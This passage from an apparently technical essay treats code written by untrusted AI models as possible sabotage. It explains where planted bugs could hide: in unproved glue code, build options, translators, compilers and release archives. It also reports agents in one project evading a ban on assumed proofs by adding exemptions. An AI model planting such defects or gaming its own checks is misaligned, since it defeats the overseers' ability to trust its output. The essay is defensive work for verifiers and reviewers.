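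The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but may copy in far more. When the post appeared, the bug affected every version of Lean and a fix was pending.

The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. It took the size of the compressed data from the archive's header and tried to allocate that much memory without checking whether the file was that large, so a tiny archive with a false size could crash the program. The ordinary unzip program makes this check. This part of lean-zip had no theorems, and the round-trip theorem couldn't have helped, because it applies only to data that lean-zip has compressed itself. Comparing the size with the real file would also have closed the route by which the fuzzers reached the runtime fault.

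The clean result for the rest of the code is impressive, but the theorems may not be the only reason for it. Lean itself prevents most memory errors, and the test included no unverified Lean program for comparison. The fuzzers were also set up to detect crashes and memory errors, so they would probably have missed a planted rule that extracted the wrong file on one particular date.

### A trust manifest

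Both faults were in places that a careful list of unproved code, called a *trust manifest*, would have included. For an archive program like this one, the manifest might begin as follows.

| Unproved part | What users rely on it to do | Harm if it doesn't | Other safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | Return the bytes that are in the file | The program processes the wrong data | Review of every line |
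| Archive parser | Pass on the right data and its true size | Wrong files, or a crash | Size checks and fuzzing now, a proof later |
| Runtime | Reserve as much memory as the program requests | Memory corruption | Prompt updates and a sandbox |
| Command-line wrapper | Act only on the files the user named | Lost or overwritten files | Access to one folder only |

The specification, the verifier and the rest of the trusted computing base belong on the list too. For each entry, it helps to record how long the code is, who wrote it and who has read it. Philipp, for example, lists the compilers and translation software behind the certificate checkers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* and says that no human read the trusted parsers.

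The column about what users rely on is the most useful because it gives a reviewer something definite to check. For example, *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a program that decides whether to grant requests, with a proof that the deployed code agrees with the mathematical rule for every policy and request. The paper's table of assumptions includes one hand-written component with no proof, which copies bytes into the buffer that the proved code reads. If that component copied from the wrong position, the proved code would make a correct decision about the wrong request.

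People forget to update lists, so software should produce the manifest where it can. *Vx* (2026) describes a new programming language whose compiler can list all the trusted code in a program, including code from the standard libraries. Another setting makes the compiler refuse any package that contains trusted code. However, a programmer can declare a function from another language to be safe, even if it can run any command on the computer, and calls to it then look like ordinary calls. The declaration still appears on the list, so reviewers have to trace the function from there to every place where the program uses it.

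The untrusted author must not be able to add to the list of code exempt from proof. In the SPARK project, the agents began exempting code in many places after their instructions forbade them to assume failing proof steps. Philipp couldn't ban exemptions altogether, because network connections need them, and relied on written instructions and human review. A defender can be stricter by agreeing on the exempt files beforehand and making the build fail if any other file contains an exemption.

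### Thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs

A dispute over two cryptographic libraries shows what can go wrong when the documentation doesn't match the build on which code has a proof. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libcrux and hpke-rs libraries. Nine were in unverified code. One of these mixed up the order of bytes on some machines and caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, a 32-bit message counter returned to zero after 2³² (about 4.3 billion) messages. The library then reused numbers that must never repeat under the same key, which can let an attacker read or forge messages.

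Kobeissi places the other four inside the verification boundary, in specifications and proofs. Three of them concern ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that should resist quantum computers. One step of ML-KEM expands a d-bit number y by multiplying it by 3329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. Programmers do this rounding by adding half the divisor and then rounding down. The specification added 1664 instead, which is the right number for the reverse operation. For d = 4 and y = 1, this gives:

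- correct: (3329 + 8) / 16, rounded down, is 208
- specification: (3329 + 1664) / 16, rounded down, is 312

The library's actual code computed 208. The specification is wrong for every input at four of the five sizes of d listed in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, a post from Kobeissi's firm. The post says this of all five sizes, but at d = 11 the two constants are only 640 apart and the divisor is 2,048, so the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

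The second error was a missing step in the specification of encryption, and the code was again right. The third was a false lemma in a proof. It stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, fit into one bit. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reported the fourth, a wrong description of a processor's multiplication instruction that the proofs for a signature method used as an axiom.

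A verifier should have rejected the false lemma, but according to Symbolic Software, the verifier never checked it. The build skipped slow proofs by default, and nothing in the project's automated runs turned them on. The project's status page listed the file as fully verified, while a comment in the file gave a weaker status. The build also skipped the proofs that would have compared the code with the two faulty specifications. An honest attempt at those proofs would have failed and exposed both errors, because correct code can't satisfy a specification that requires different answers. Symbolic Software argues instead that complete proofs would only have shown the code to be correct by the wrong definition.

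The documentation, or at least the project's general claims, presented the files containing these four errors as verified, so by that standard the errors were inside the boundary. If the boundary includes only code that a verifier had checked, at least the three ML-KEM errors were outside it. A defender should use this stricter standard and derive the manifest from a build that runs every proof.

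Cryspen's reply came before these four errors were published. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) says that verification removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of the code, so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest, and that it was never a promise of bug-free code. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen has always explained to users what it verifies and what it assumes, that libcrux is a young library in pre-release, and that its documentation records which modules have which proofs. The company had begun to make that documentation more precise. Bhargavan also takes personal responsibility for one of the bugs, in code for a type of machine that the tests hadn't covered.

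The reply gives a longer record from HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Engineers generate its 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified code, and add about 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, people found errors in the specifications twice. They more often found bugs in the unverified C, which is about 1.3% of the code. Bhargavan said nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code and expressed interest in hearing of one. This prompted Symbolic Software to look for one.

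The two sides still disagree on some points. Bhargavan writes that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software says that the automated runs skipped the slow proofs. Both statements can be true if a skipped proof counted as passed. Symbolic Software also complains that the reply dealt with only two of the six vulnerabilities public at the time and didn't mention hpke-rs. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan later telling a news site about the security notices, "we did not do great with these advisories."

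Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, has a commercial interest because it has released a competitor to hpke-rs. That is a reason to be careful with its general verdict on Cryspen, but anyone can check the rounding error with a calculator. Kobeissi also found the same kinds of boundary failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed in how they managed these failures, in their documentation, whether the proofs ran automatically and how clearly they stated the scope.

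None of these bugs looks deliberate, but a saboteur could have exploited the arrangement, because the status page listed a file as verified while nobody was checking its proof.

### The other thousand lines

A project might report that 90% of its code has proofs. How much protection that gives depends on who writes the bugs. Take a program of 10,000 lines with 50 honest bugs spread evenly through it, and suppose that 9,000 lines have proofs that exclude every bug in them. The proofs then remove

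0.9 × 50 = 45 bugs

and leave five. A deliberate author needs only one bug and can choose where it goes. It goes into the other 1,000 lines, where the proofs remove none of it.

The proofs still help, because reviewers now have less to read. If they have 100 hours, they can spend 36 seconds on each of 10,000 lines or six minutes on each of 1,000. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of spotting a planted bug in 36 seconds. If ten times the attention worked like ten independent looks, the chance would rise to

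1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Repeated looks are not independent, since someone who has misunderstood a line once will probably misunderstand it again. The true figure is likely to lie somewhere between 10% and 65%, and closer to the top if different people do the looking. (The 10% is invented, and a well-hidden bug could have a much lower chance of discovery.)

The calculation rests on several other assumptions that may not hold:

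- Honest bugs are evenly spread. In HACL* they were much denser in the unproved code, so the proofs probably removed less than their share of the total.
- The proofs exclude every bug in the lines they cover. That requires a complete specification.
- All 100 hours go to the unproved lines. In practice somebody also has to review the specification. If that takes half the time, each unproved line gets five times the attention instead of ten.
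- All lines are equally hard to review. Glue code often depends on the behaviour of an operating system or a device, which the reviewer has to look up.
- The unproved part stays at 1,000 lines. If the untrusted author decides what gets a proof, it can leave more outside and say that the proofs were too hard.

The percentage of proved code is a poor measure of protection against sabotage. The number of unproved lines and what they can do matter much more.

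### Moving the boundary outward

The most direct remedy is to prove more. *Peregrine* (2026) does this for a tool that checks whether two programs for handling network traffic behave the same. The tool turns the comparison into a query for the solver Z3. All the complicated work of building the query happens in code with a proof. The only trusted function that the developers wrote themselves replaces each symbol in the finished query with Z3's name for it, one for one. A saboteur would have trouble hiding anything in a function that simple. (Z3 itself and part of the language's standard library are still on the trusted list.)

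A good design also keeps the unproved code from growing with the program. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) describes software for small devices in which a proved function receives each event, such as a button press, and returns the action to take. Unproved code delivers the events and carries out the actions. New features go into the proved function, and the unproved code changes only when the device needs a new kind of action or other basic support. A defender who has reviewed the unproved code therefore doesn't have to review it again each time an untrusted author adds a feature.

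*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent effort, in which AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal's messages. The proofs are about the machine code the processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler. They take up about 6.5 million lines and rely on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor.

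At six minutes a line, reviewing 26,000 lines would take 2,600 hours, well over a year of one person's work. Other projects could share much of that work, since they can use the same description of the processor. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messages built on libsignal, rather than the whole app. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, side channels and key generation among the things the proofs leave out. An untrusted author of the phone app could still copy messages before the proved code encrypted them.

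Extending proofs to more of the code replaces some of the trust in code with trust in descriptions of what lies beneath it. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptographic library, consists of assembly code written by AI models, with proofs that it is correct and constant-time. Models also wrote the descriptions of the algorithms and processors, which humans then reviewed by hand. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) likewise relies on descriptions of special processor instructions, which its developers copied carefully from the manufacturers' manuals. Cryspen's wrong multiplication was an error in this sort of description. Such descriptions are still easier to check than glue code, because a reviewer can run them alongside the real processor and compare the results.

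### Glue from a trusted author

Some code will remain unproved, but a person or a trusted model can write it instead of the untrusted model. This is practical when the glue code is short and simple, and it gets simpler if all the decisions are in the proved part. The byte-copying component in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* has no branches and does the same thing whatever data it receives. Reviewers can compare it line by line with a table of positions.

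The defender also has to design the interface between the two parts. An untrusted author could make it so awkward that the trusted author needs hundreds of lines of glue code, or could give two similar functions confusing names in the hope that someone calls the wrong one. Trusted authors also make honest mistakes. Users found bugs in HACL*'s unproved C code, mostly on kinds of machine that the project hadn't tested.

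### Several kinds of check

The SPARK project shows how other checks can catch what proofs miss. Agents running GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 wrote nearly all of its 77,700 lines, and the verifier established 49,280 proof steps. The proofs cover full functional correctness for a few components, but for most they show only that the code has no run-time errors, not that it gives the right answers. A single file can therefore contain both proved and unproved behavior.

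Philipp put four automatic checks behind one another, with human review on top:

1. Proofs, which cover all inputs but only the stated properties.
2. Known-answer tests, which compare the output with official examples, byte for byte.
3. Tests against independent programs that follow the same standard.
4. Timing tests, which look for code whose running time depends on secrets.

Two defects show why the later checks were necessary. One was in FrodoKEM, another method for agreeing on keys. The agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. Every proof step passed, as did the known-answer tests for the smallest version, and only the tests for the larger versions failed.

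The other was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Each side computes its encryption keys from a shared secret K, a hash H of the opening messages, a letter X for the purpose of the key, and a session number:

- standard: hash(K, H, X, session)
- agent's code: hash(K, X, H, session)

The proofs were all valid because nobody had specified the order. The opening exchange also worked, since it depends on H but not on these keys. The first encrypted message failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would have exchanged encrypted messages successfully, because both would have contained the same mistake.

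These checks are weaker against sabotage because a dishonest author can plan around the public official examples and any fixed exchange with OpenSSH. Philipp also warns that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same wrong assumption into both, and a saboteur could do that on purpose. The defender should therefore write the tests or get them from somebody else, and keep some of them secret.

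Philipp proposes reviving *N-version programming*, in which independent authors write the same program from the same standard. Several versions used to be too expensive for most projects, but AI has made them cheap. Running the versions side by side in use exposes a hidden trigger when it makes one version give a different answer from the others. This works only if the versions don't share the trigger, so they shouldn't all come from one model. It also needs an exact standard, because two unsabotaged programs can differ wherever the standard leaves a choice.

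### Containing the rest

The remaining unproved code can do less harm if it has less access. This is usually done with a sandbox, which can limit access to both files and the network. An archive parser, for example, only needs to read one file and write to one folder, so its sandbox can block the network and keep it from sending anybody's files away.

But the sandbox is software too, and most sandboxes have no proof. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) mentions a flaw in Linux that let ordinary programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. The paper proposes proving that a layer between an AI agent and the outside world enforces a policy no matter what the agent requests. The agent can act only by sending this layer a request from a fixed list of types, such as "read this file".

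In the Dafny code, the AI is a function with no body. Dafny knows the type of the value it returns and nothing else, so it has to consider every possible value. Verification researchers call this *havoc*. For each step, let s be the layer's state before the request, a the request, e the effect the layer produces and s′ the state afterwards. The policy is a formula Π, and the theorem is that

Π(s, a, e, s′) holds at every step, for every sequence of requests

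Moon and Varshney tested the idea on PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. Their policy has three rules: the agent may read files only inside its workspace, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. The argument goes as follows:

1. Describe a simplified model of the layer and prove that it obeys the policy for every possible request. If a request is for a file outside the workspace, the model's only permitted response is to do nothing.
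2. Prove that the real layer and the model start in matching states.
3. Prove that for every step the real layer can take, the model can take a matching step with the same request and a corresponding effect, and that the two end in matching states again.
4. Prove that if the model's step obeys the policy, so does the real layer's.

By induction, the real layer then obeys the policy for as long as it runs. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's training, abilities or aims, so a more capable agent gains no advantage *through this interface*. The same reasoning applies to unproved code from an untrusted author. The defender assumes the code may send the layer anything and proves that the layer still obeys the policy.

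This works only if all effects go through the interface, a condition Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*. Their theorem doesn't cover direct calls to the operating system, runtime bugs or hardware faults. The condition matters even more for unproved code than for an agent that only produces text, because running code can try to call the operating system directly. The defender should run the code in a separate, sandboxed process that can communicate only with the verified layer, which controls what passes through.

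The policy can achieve more when the requests are narrow. If one of them is "run this command", the layer can check that the agent made a permitted request but has little control over what the command does. Moon and Varshney's model also excludes timing, side channels, and anything that depends on the meaning of a text, such as whether an answer is true or deceptive.

The formula has two further limits that matter for sabotage. First, it judges one step at a time, but checking secrecy requires comparing runs. Suppose the unproved code may read workspace files and use an approved web-search tool. It could put a file's contents into a search query, and each step would obey the three PocketFlow rules. A stricter policy can block this by forbidding all searches after the code has read a confidential file, but this also blocks harmless searches. Second, the formula is only a safety property, which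 forbids certain behavior but doesn't require the program to do its job, so a backup program could obey it and quietly stop making backups.

The policy can also hold only because it applies to nothing, and this can go unnoticed. Moon and Varshney had AI models write the formal descriptions from a template with a fixed set of recorded effects. One test program had effects that didn't match the template. When the model could see that program's code, it left the relevant record blank, so the rule about that record was true because the record contained nothing that could break it. The description passed all three of their quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof. They recommend also checking that each rule applies to at least one thing that can happen.

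Confining unproved code doesn't stop it from passing on wrong data. In the access-control system, seL4 isolates the byte-copying component from the rest of the machine, but a wrong copy would still reach the proved code and lead to a wrong decision. Similarly, a sandboxed archive parser could extract a subtly altered document into the right folder. The proved code can sometimes catch this by checking the data it receives, for instance against a cryptographic signature made by the document's author. Where no such check exists, the code that handles the data needs to be proved or written by a trusted author.

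## Making sure the program that runs is the one that was proved

The proof applies to the program's source code, but the processor runs a *binary*, a file of machine instructions that other software produces from that code. An untrusted author who can influence how the binary is produced can submit correct source code with a valid proof and still get a different program to run.

The table follows a program from its proof to the machine that runs it. A *fingerprint* is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. With a good formula, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same fingerprint, so comparing fingerprints is practically as good as comparing the files.

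| Step | What could make the running program differ | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation for the verifier | The translator changes or leaves out part of the program | Proof or tests that both versions behave alike, and a fresh translation at every build |
| Compilation | The compiler has a bug or a backdoor | A verified compiler, or a check of the binary against the source |
| Options | A setting changes what the code means or selects other code | A fixed list of settings that the author can't edit |
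| Dependencies | The build uses a different library version from the proof | A fingerprint for every library |
| Packaging | The release archive contains files that the reviewed source doesn't | A build straight from the reviewed source |
| Deployment | The machine runs an old or altered binary | A fingerprint check before the program starts |

Build options are easy to overlook. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a verifier for generated C code that reads the code using whatever version of the Clang compiler the user has installed. Its developers leave users to make sure that other settings, another version or another compiler don't change what the program does. That is reasonable to ask of an honest engineer, but an untrusted author with access to the build file could break this condition with one line, just as a build setting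 can select an unproved variant of a library.

### The hax study

Cryspen's hax, the tool behind many of the libcrux proofs, translates Rust into F*, a language with its own verifier. The proof is about the F* version, but the Rust compiler builds the program from the original Rust. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) looked for security problems in the compiled program that a proof about the F* version would miss. Each of its five example programs had to compile, go through hax without a warning, pass ordinary tests and still have a security gap. According to Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade*, F* fully verified three of the five.

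One of the three is about overflow. An 8-bit number can't exceed 255, so 200 + 100 doesn't fit. In a debug build, which developers use for testing, Rust stops the program with an error, but in an ordinary release build it carries on with 300 − 256 = 44. The F* version always treats overflow as an error, as the debug build does. This difference matters when unproved code calls the function with numbers outside its precondition, because the released program silently returns a wrong answer. A build setting makes release builds stop too, and a defender should turn it on.

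ChaCha20, a widely used cipher, rotates the bits of numbers by fixed amounts such as 16. The F* library declared that rotation exists but didn't define what it computes, and Symbolic Software argues that a cipher with a rotation of 15 would therefore verify equally well. That would happen only if the specification were weak, for example if it required only that the program not crash. Leaving an operation undefined doesn't make false statements about it provable. If the specification required a rotation by 16, the verifier would reject the program because it could not prove that a rotation by 15 gives the same result.

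The remaining program that passed relied on a false assumption, a bypass that a defender should already be refusing.

The two programs that failed contain loops that repeat until a random candidate is acceptable. To show that a loop ends, F* needs a quantity that falls with every pass. If the programmer doesn't name one, hax supplies the constant 0, which never falls. A tutorial by Cryspen explains that this default always produces an error in F*, so the problem is visible, although Symbolic Software calls it a silent gap because the verifier can then establish nothing about the loop. Symbolic Software attributes the two failures to a limitation of F* unrelated to this default. The danger comes from a setting that accepts files containing such loops without fully checking them, and Symbolic Software says that projects using hax rely on it.

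The most important gap for sabotage may be code that runs automatically when a Rust program discards a value. Programmers can define this code themselves, for instance to wipe a key from memory. The F* version doesn't model it, so an untrusted author could put something there that no theorem covers. The study has no example program for this gap. A defender can forbid such code in proved files or have people read all of it.

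Cryspen doesn't seem to have replied to the study directly, but its developers had never said that the translation was proved correct. Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues write in *hax* that they provide no formal guarantee for it and instead run the same tests on the Rust code and the translated code. Two months before the study appeared, Bhargavan also listed hax, F* and the Rust compiler among the things that need careful review and testing.

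Some of the gaps have since narrowed, though Cryspen hasn't linked the changes to the study. Cryspen's *This Month in Hax* (2026) lists a concrete definition of left rotation among May's changes. Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) introduces a second route, from Rust to Lean, through a tool called Aeneas. Symbolic Software had named Aeneas's approach as the way to handle the automatic cleanup code. The F* route still uses the older translator.

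Cryspen's *Core-models* describes new tests for the part of hax that stands in for Rust's standard library. Developers now write these stand-ins in Rust, so they can run each one alongside the real function and compare the results. The tests must reach every line, with a few exceptions, and a weekly mutation test looks for weak spots in them. This should catch honest mistakes well, but an untrusted author that can't modify hax can still search for a fault the tests missed and write a program that depends on it.

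### Compilers with a proof

The next translation, from source code to machine instructions, can have its own correctness proof. The C compiler CompCert has a proof that whenever it successfully compiles a program whose behaviour the C language defines, the resulting assembly code has the same observable behaviour. An untrusted author may write a program whose behaviour is undefined. For example, C doesn't define what happens when a program reads outside an array, so CompCert's theorem doesn't cover a program that does. The defender needs a proof of memory safety before the theorem provides much assurance.

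*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what CompCert's correctness theorem does not cover. The verified part of the compiler produces a data structure that describes the instructions. Unproved code then expands some of those instructions into longer sequences and prints everything as text, which an ordinary assembler and linker turn into a binary.

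Faults did occur there. A version of CompCert for a particular processor printed the instruction "nand" as "and". For the bit patterns 1100 and 1010, the two give opposite answers:

- and: 1000
- nand: 0111

The instruction is rare, and developers found the bug only when they compiled randomly generated programs. Another bug, in the code for copying blocks of memory, could produce incorrect programs on four types of processor without warning.

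Monniaux and Boulmé also found that CompCert's description of some instructions omitted registers that those instructions overwrite. No released version seems to have produced wrong code because of this, but somebody could have added a new optimisation, given a valid proof of it based on the faulty description, and made the compiler generate wrong programs. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that CompCert's designers would exploit a bug in their proof assistant, which is a reasonable assumption about those designers but not about an untrusted model that writes optimisations.

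Even with CompCert, the build settings need protection, because some options switch on unproved features, such as assembly code inside a C program. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, report that Framatome strictly avoids these features in software for nuclear reactors. They also replaced the unproved code for memory copies with a proved version in a variant of CompCert, mainly for speed, but this also shrank the trusted computing base.

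CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, generates machine code directly, so it doesn't need a separate assembler. Its main practical drawback for a defender is that most existing software is written in other languages.

### Checking each binary

With *translation validation*, the defender uses an ordinary compiler and then checks each result against its input. If the check is sound, this works no matter how large or faulty the compiler is.

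Framatome makes this kind of check one stage earlier, before compilation. Its engineers draw reactor controls as diagrams of blocks and wires, and a generator turns each diagram into C. A separate program then checks that the diagram and the C code contain the same blocks with the same settings, that the same wires connect them, and that each block runs after the blocks that feed it. Blocks that store a value for the next cycle get special treatment. Two blocks with no path between them may run in either order, so the program checks ordering constraints instead of requiring one fixed sequence. Berard and Kreckel write that the checking program must share no source code with the generator, because a fault in both could hide an error. The CompCert compiler starts only after this check succeeds, and no user may intervene between the stages.

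seL4, the operating-system core, has such a check on its binary. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives two reasons. The compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably contains bugs, and it might also interpret C differently from the proofs. That second problem would remain with CompCert, as Heiser argues in a statement that Monniaux and Boulmé quote. CompCert's theorem and seL4's proofs use different logics and may disagree about what a C program means. Two correct theorems don't add up to one guarantee if they are about slightly different languages.

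seL4's tools convert the C code, as the proofs understand it, and the binary into a common language of graphs. Automatic solvers then try to prove that the binary does only what the C code permits. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* reports that on one type of ARM processor this worked for every function with a correctness proof at a low level of compiler optimisation, and for many functions at a higher level.

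The result applies only to particular builds. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists nine configurations, and only one has binary correctness among its verified properties. Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced the same result for RISC-V processors, but the RISC-V entries on the list don't include it. A defender would have to find out whether the announcement or the list is current before relying on the RISC-V result. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the compiler settings also have to be right, and the proofs still assume that about 340 lines of ARM assembly, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware work correctly.

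Proofs done directly on machine code, like those for Necula and Lee's packet filters and for libsignal, don't need this step, but somebody still has to make sure that the device runs the exact bytes that were proved.

### Thompson's compiler

Anyone who relies on a proof about source code has to consider that the compiler might be malicious. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the problem in 1974 in a security study of the operating system Multics, and Ken Thompson made it famous in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, retells Thompson's argument, which has three stages:

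1. Somebody changes a compiler so that it recognises the login program and adds a secret way in. The login program's source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can find the change.
2. Compilers are often written in their own language, so the compiler also compiles new versions of itself. The attacker makes it recognise its own source code and insert both changes again.
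3. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source code. From now on every source file is clean, and the binary keeps passing the changes on to its successors.

Thompson built such a compiler and got another group at Bell Labs to use it, and they never noticed. He also tampered with the disassembler, a tool that displays a program's machine instructions, so that it would not show the addition.

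A proof about the login program's source code would have been valid throughout, and so would a proof about the compiler's source code. This is why Wolfgang Goerigk, whom Wheeler cites, argues that compiler proofs have to extend to the compiler's own binary. CompCert's proofs don't cover its binary. Its developers wrote most of the compiler in a proof assistant, which converts it to the programming language OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler then produces the program people run. CakeML's developers closed this gap by running their compiler on its own source code inside a proof assistant, so their theorem covers the resulting machine code. The proof assistant itself still ran on software and hardware that had no such proof.

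Validating the finished binary, as seL4 does, addresses the problem more directly because the check covers anything the compiler added. The check has to run on a machine whose software wasn't built with the suspect compiler, or the checking tools might misreport what the binary contains, as Thompson's disassembler did.

AI models can create a similar problem. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had Claude Code write a coding agent from a 926-word description, and the new agent then wrote a working version of itself from the same description. Monperrus warns that a compromise in a model's weights could pass undetected into every program generated this way, and recommends keeping the model version fixed and saving full logs. Keeping the version fixed doesn't help if that version is the untrusted author. Requiring proofs does stop the compromise from spreading this way, but only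 as long as the model doesn't also write the verifier or the compiler.

Models can already write compilers, though not very good ones at first. In *claude c compiler*, Regehr (2026) cites tests in which a C compiler written by Claude mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another. These bugs look accidental, but a deliberate one would be hard to spot among them.

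### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's *diverse double-compiling* tests whether a compiler's binary matches its source code. Let A be the suspect binary, s its published source code, and T a different compiler. Write c(s, X) for the binary that compiler X produces from s. In the simplest case, where A compiles its own source code, the test goes as follows:

1. Compile s with A and check that c(s, A) = A. Thompson's compiler also passes this test, so it shows only that the build is repeatable.
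2. Compile s with T to get B = c(s, T). B usually differs from A, because T chooses different machine instructions.
3. Compile s with B to get C = c(s, B).
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A is honest, then A and B are two translations of the same source code. They contain different instructions but do the same job, so they produce the same output when they compile s:

C = c(s, B) = c(s, A) = A

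If A has an addition that isn't in s, and T doesn't insert the same addition, then C lacks it and the comparison fails.

T only has to be trustworthy for this test. It can be slow, or even malicious in ways that don't affect the result. To pass, an attacker has to put a matching addition into T as well, and the defender can repeat the test with several compilers of different origins.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, formally proves the method and applies it to four compilers, including GCC and a small one with a deliberate Thompson-style corruption. It worked on GCC only after many failed attempts. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a compiler bug or a build that doesn't give the same result every time.

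A match establishes that the source code s accurately describes the compiler A, but it doesn't show that s is harmless, because an attacker could leave the backdoor in s and hope nobody reads it. Double-compiling therefore works best together with a proof about the compiler's source code, where one exists.

### Reproducible builds and XZ Utils

A build is *reproducible* if anyone who starts from the same source code, tools and instructions gets exactly the same binary. Many builds aren't, often for mundane reasons. The compiler may store the current time or a folder name in the output, or the build may process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers have to remove every such cause before two binaries can match.

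If a program's build is reproducible, an outsider can rebuild the published program and compare the result with the original, which exposes tampering on the publisher's build machine. Detecting a malicious compiler that everybody uses takes double-compiling, because everybody who rebuilt the program would get the same malicious binary.

Rebuilders also have to agree on what counts as the source code. In March 2024, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund looked into logins that took about half a second longer than usual and found a backdoor in the two latest releases of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for over two years and become one of its maintainers. The release archives included an altered build file that was missing from the public repository. During the build, this file extracted hidden code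 from files that looked like test data.

A proof about the compression code in the repository would have stayed valid, because the attack inserted the backdoor during the build. Reproducible builds alone would not have helped, because two people who built the same archive in the same way would both have got the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the altered file, but such archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference did not look suspicious. A defender should build from the reviewed repository, regenerate those files, and review everything the build reads, including test data.

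Coding agents make this more urgent because an untrusted author can get access to the build and release process without first spending two years becoming a maintainer. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) note in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* that current agents can change a program's dependencies, run code on build machines and edit the automated pipelines that test and release software.

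### A procedure for judging a build

A defender can put these defences together as follows:

1. **Keep the build files out of the author's reach.** This includes scripts, compiler settings, the list of libraries and the pipeline's own configuration. The author may ask for a change, but somebody else reviews it and makes it.
2. **Pin every tool by its fingerprint.** A version number is not enough, because somebody could replace the file behind it. The list should include the verifier, the translator, the compiler and every library.
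3. **Translate and check again from a clean copy.** The pipeline repeats any translation for the verifier and compares it with the stored one. It also reruns every proof, in the sandbox that protects the checker, and fails if a setting skips one.
4. **Build on a fresh machine.** The machine has no network connection and receives nothing from the author except the reviewed source code.
5. **Have another party rebuild it.** They should use their own machine and get their tools independently. If both parties copy the compiler from the same server, they may copy the same backdoor.
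6. **Compare the binaries byte for byte.** Any difference stops the release until somebody explains it, and that somebody should not be the untrusted author.
7. **Sign a record.** It contains the fingerprints of the frozen specification, the proof, the source code, the tools and the binary, along with the settings.
8. **Check the record at deployment.** The receiving machine refuses to start any binary whose fingerprint isn't in a valid record.

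The record is most useful if each party signs only for what it did. The proof checker signs a statement that links the specification and the proof to the source code. The builder signs one that links the source code, tools and settings to the binary. The statements form a chain only if both contain the same fingerprint for the source code. With a tool like hax, the proof is about a translation of the Rust code, so the chain needs a third statement that links the translation to the original. Without that link, the proof and the binary in the record may be unrelated.

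The record should also state how strong each link is. a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide*, the documentation for a partly verified program called Jolt, uses four labels for this: proven, checked, tested and trusted. A matching byte comparison counts as checked, because it shows that two files are identical but not what they do.

### What the standards cover

The best-known standard for build records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which has three main levels for builds. Level 1 requires a record of how the program was built. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key away from the build's own scripts, so that a malicious script can't forge a record. An early draft had a fourth level that required reproducible builds where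 possible, but version 1.0 dropped it.

Other standards cover neighbouring steps.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA, build levels | Who built the binary, how, and from which source code | Whether the source code is safe, the compiler is honest, or anyone else can reproduce the result |
| SLSA, source levels | The history of the source code and, at the top level, review by a second person | Whether the reviewer understood the change |
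| in-toto | A format for signed statements about any step | Whether a statement is true |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | A list of the program's components | Whether the binary contains exactly those components |

None of these standards requires a proof or a frozen specification. A program with a planted bug can reach SLSA's highest build level, with a record that correctly identifies the source code the bug came from. A defender can still use the same tools, because in-toto lets people define new kinds of statement, including one that links a specification and a proof to a fingerprint of the source code. No form for such a statement has been agreed yet, so the defender has to decide what it must contain and write the software that rejects any binary without one.

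## Testing the whole arrangement with planted defects

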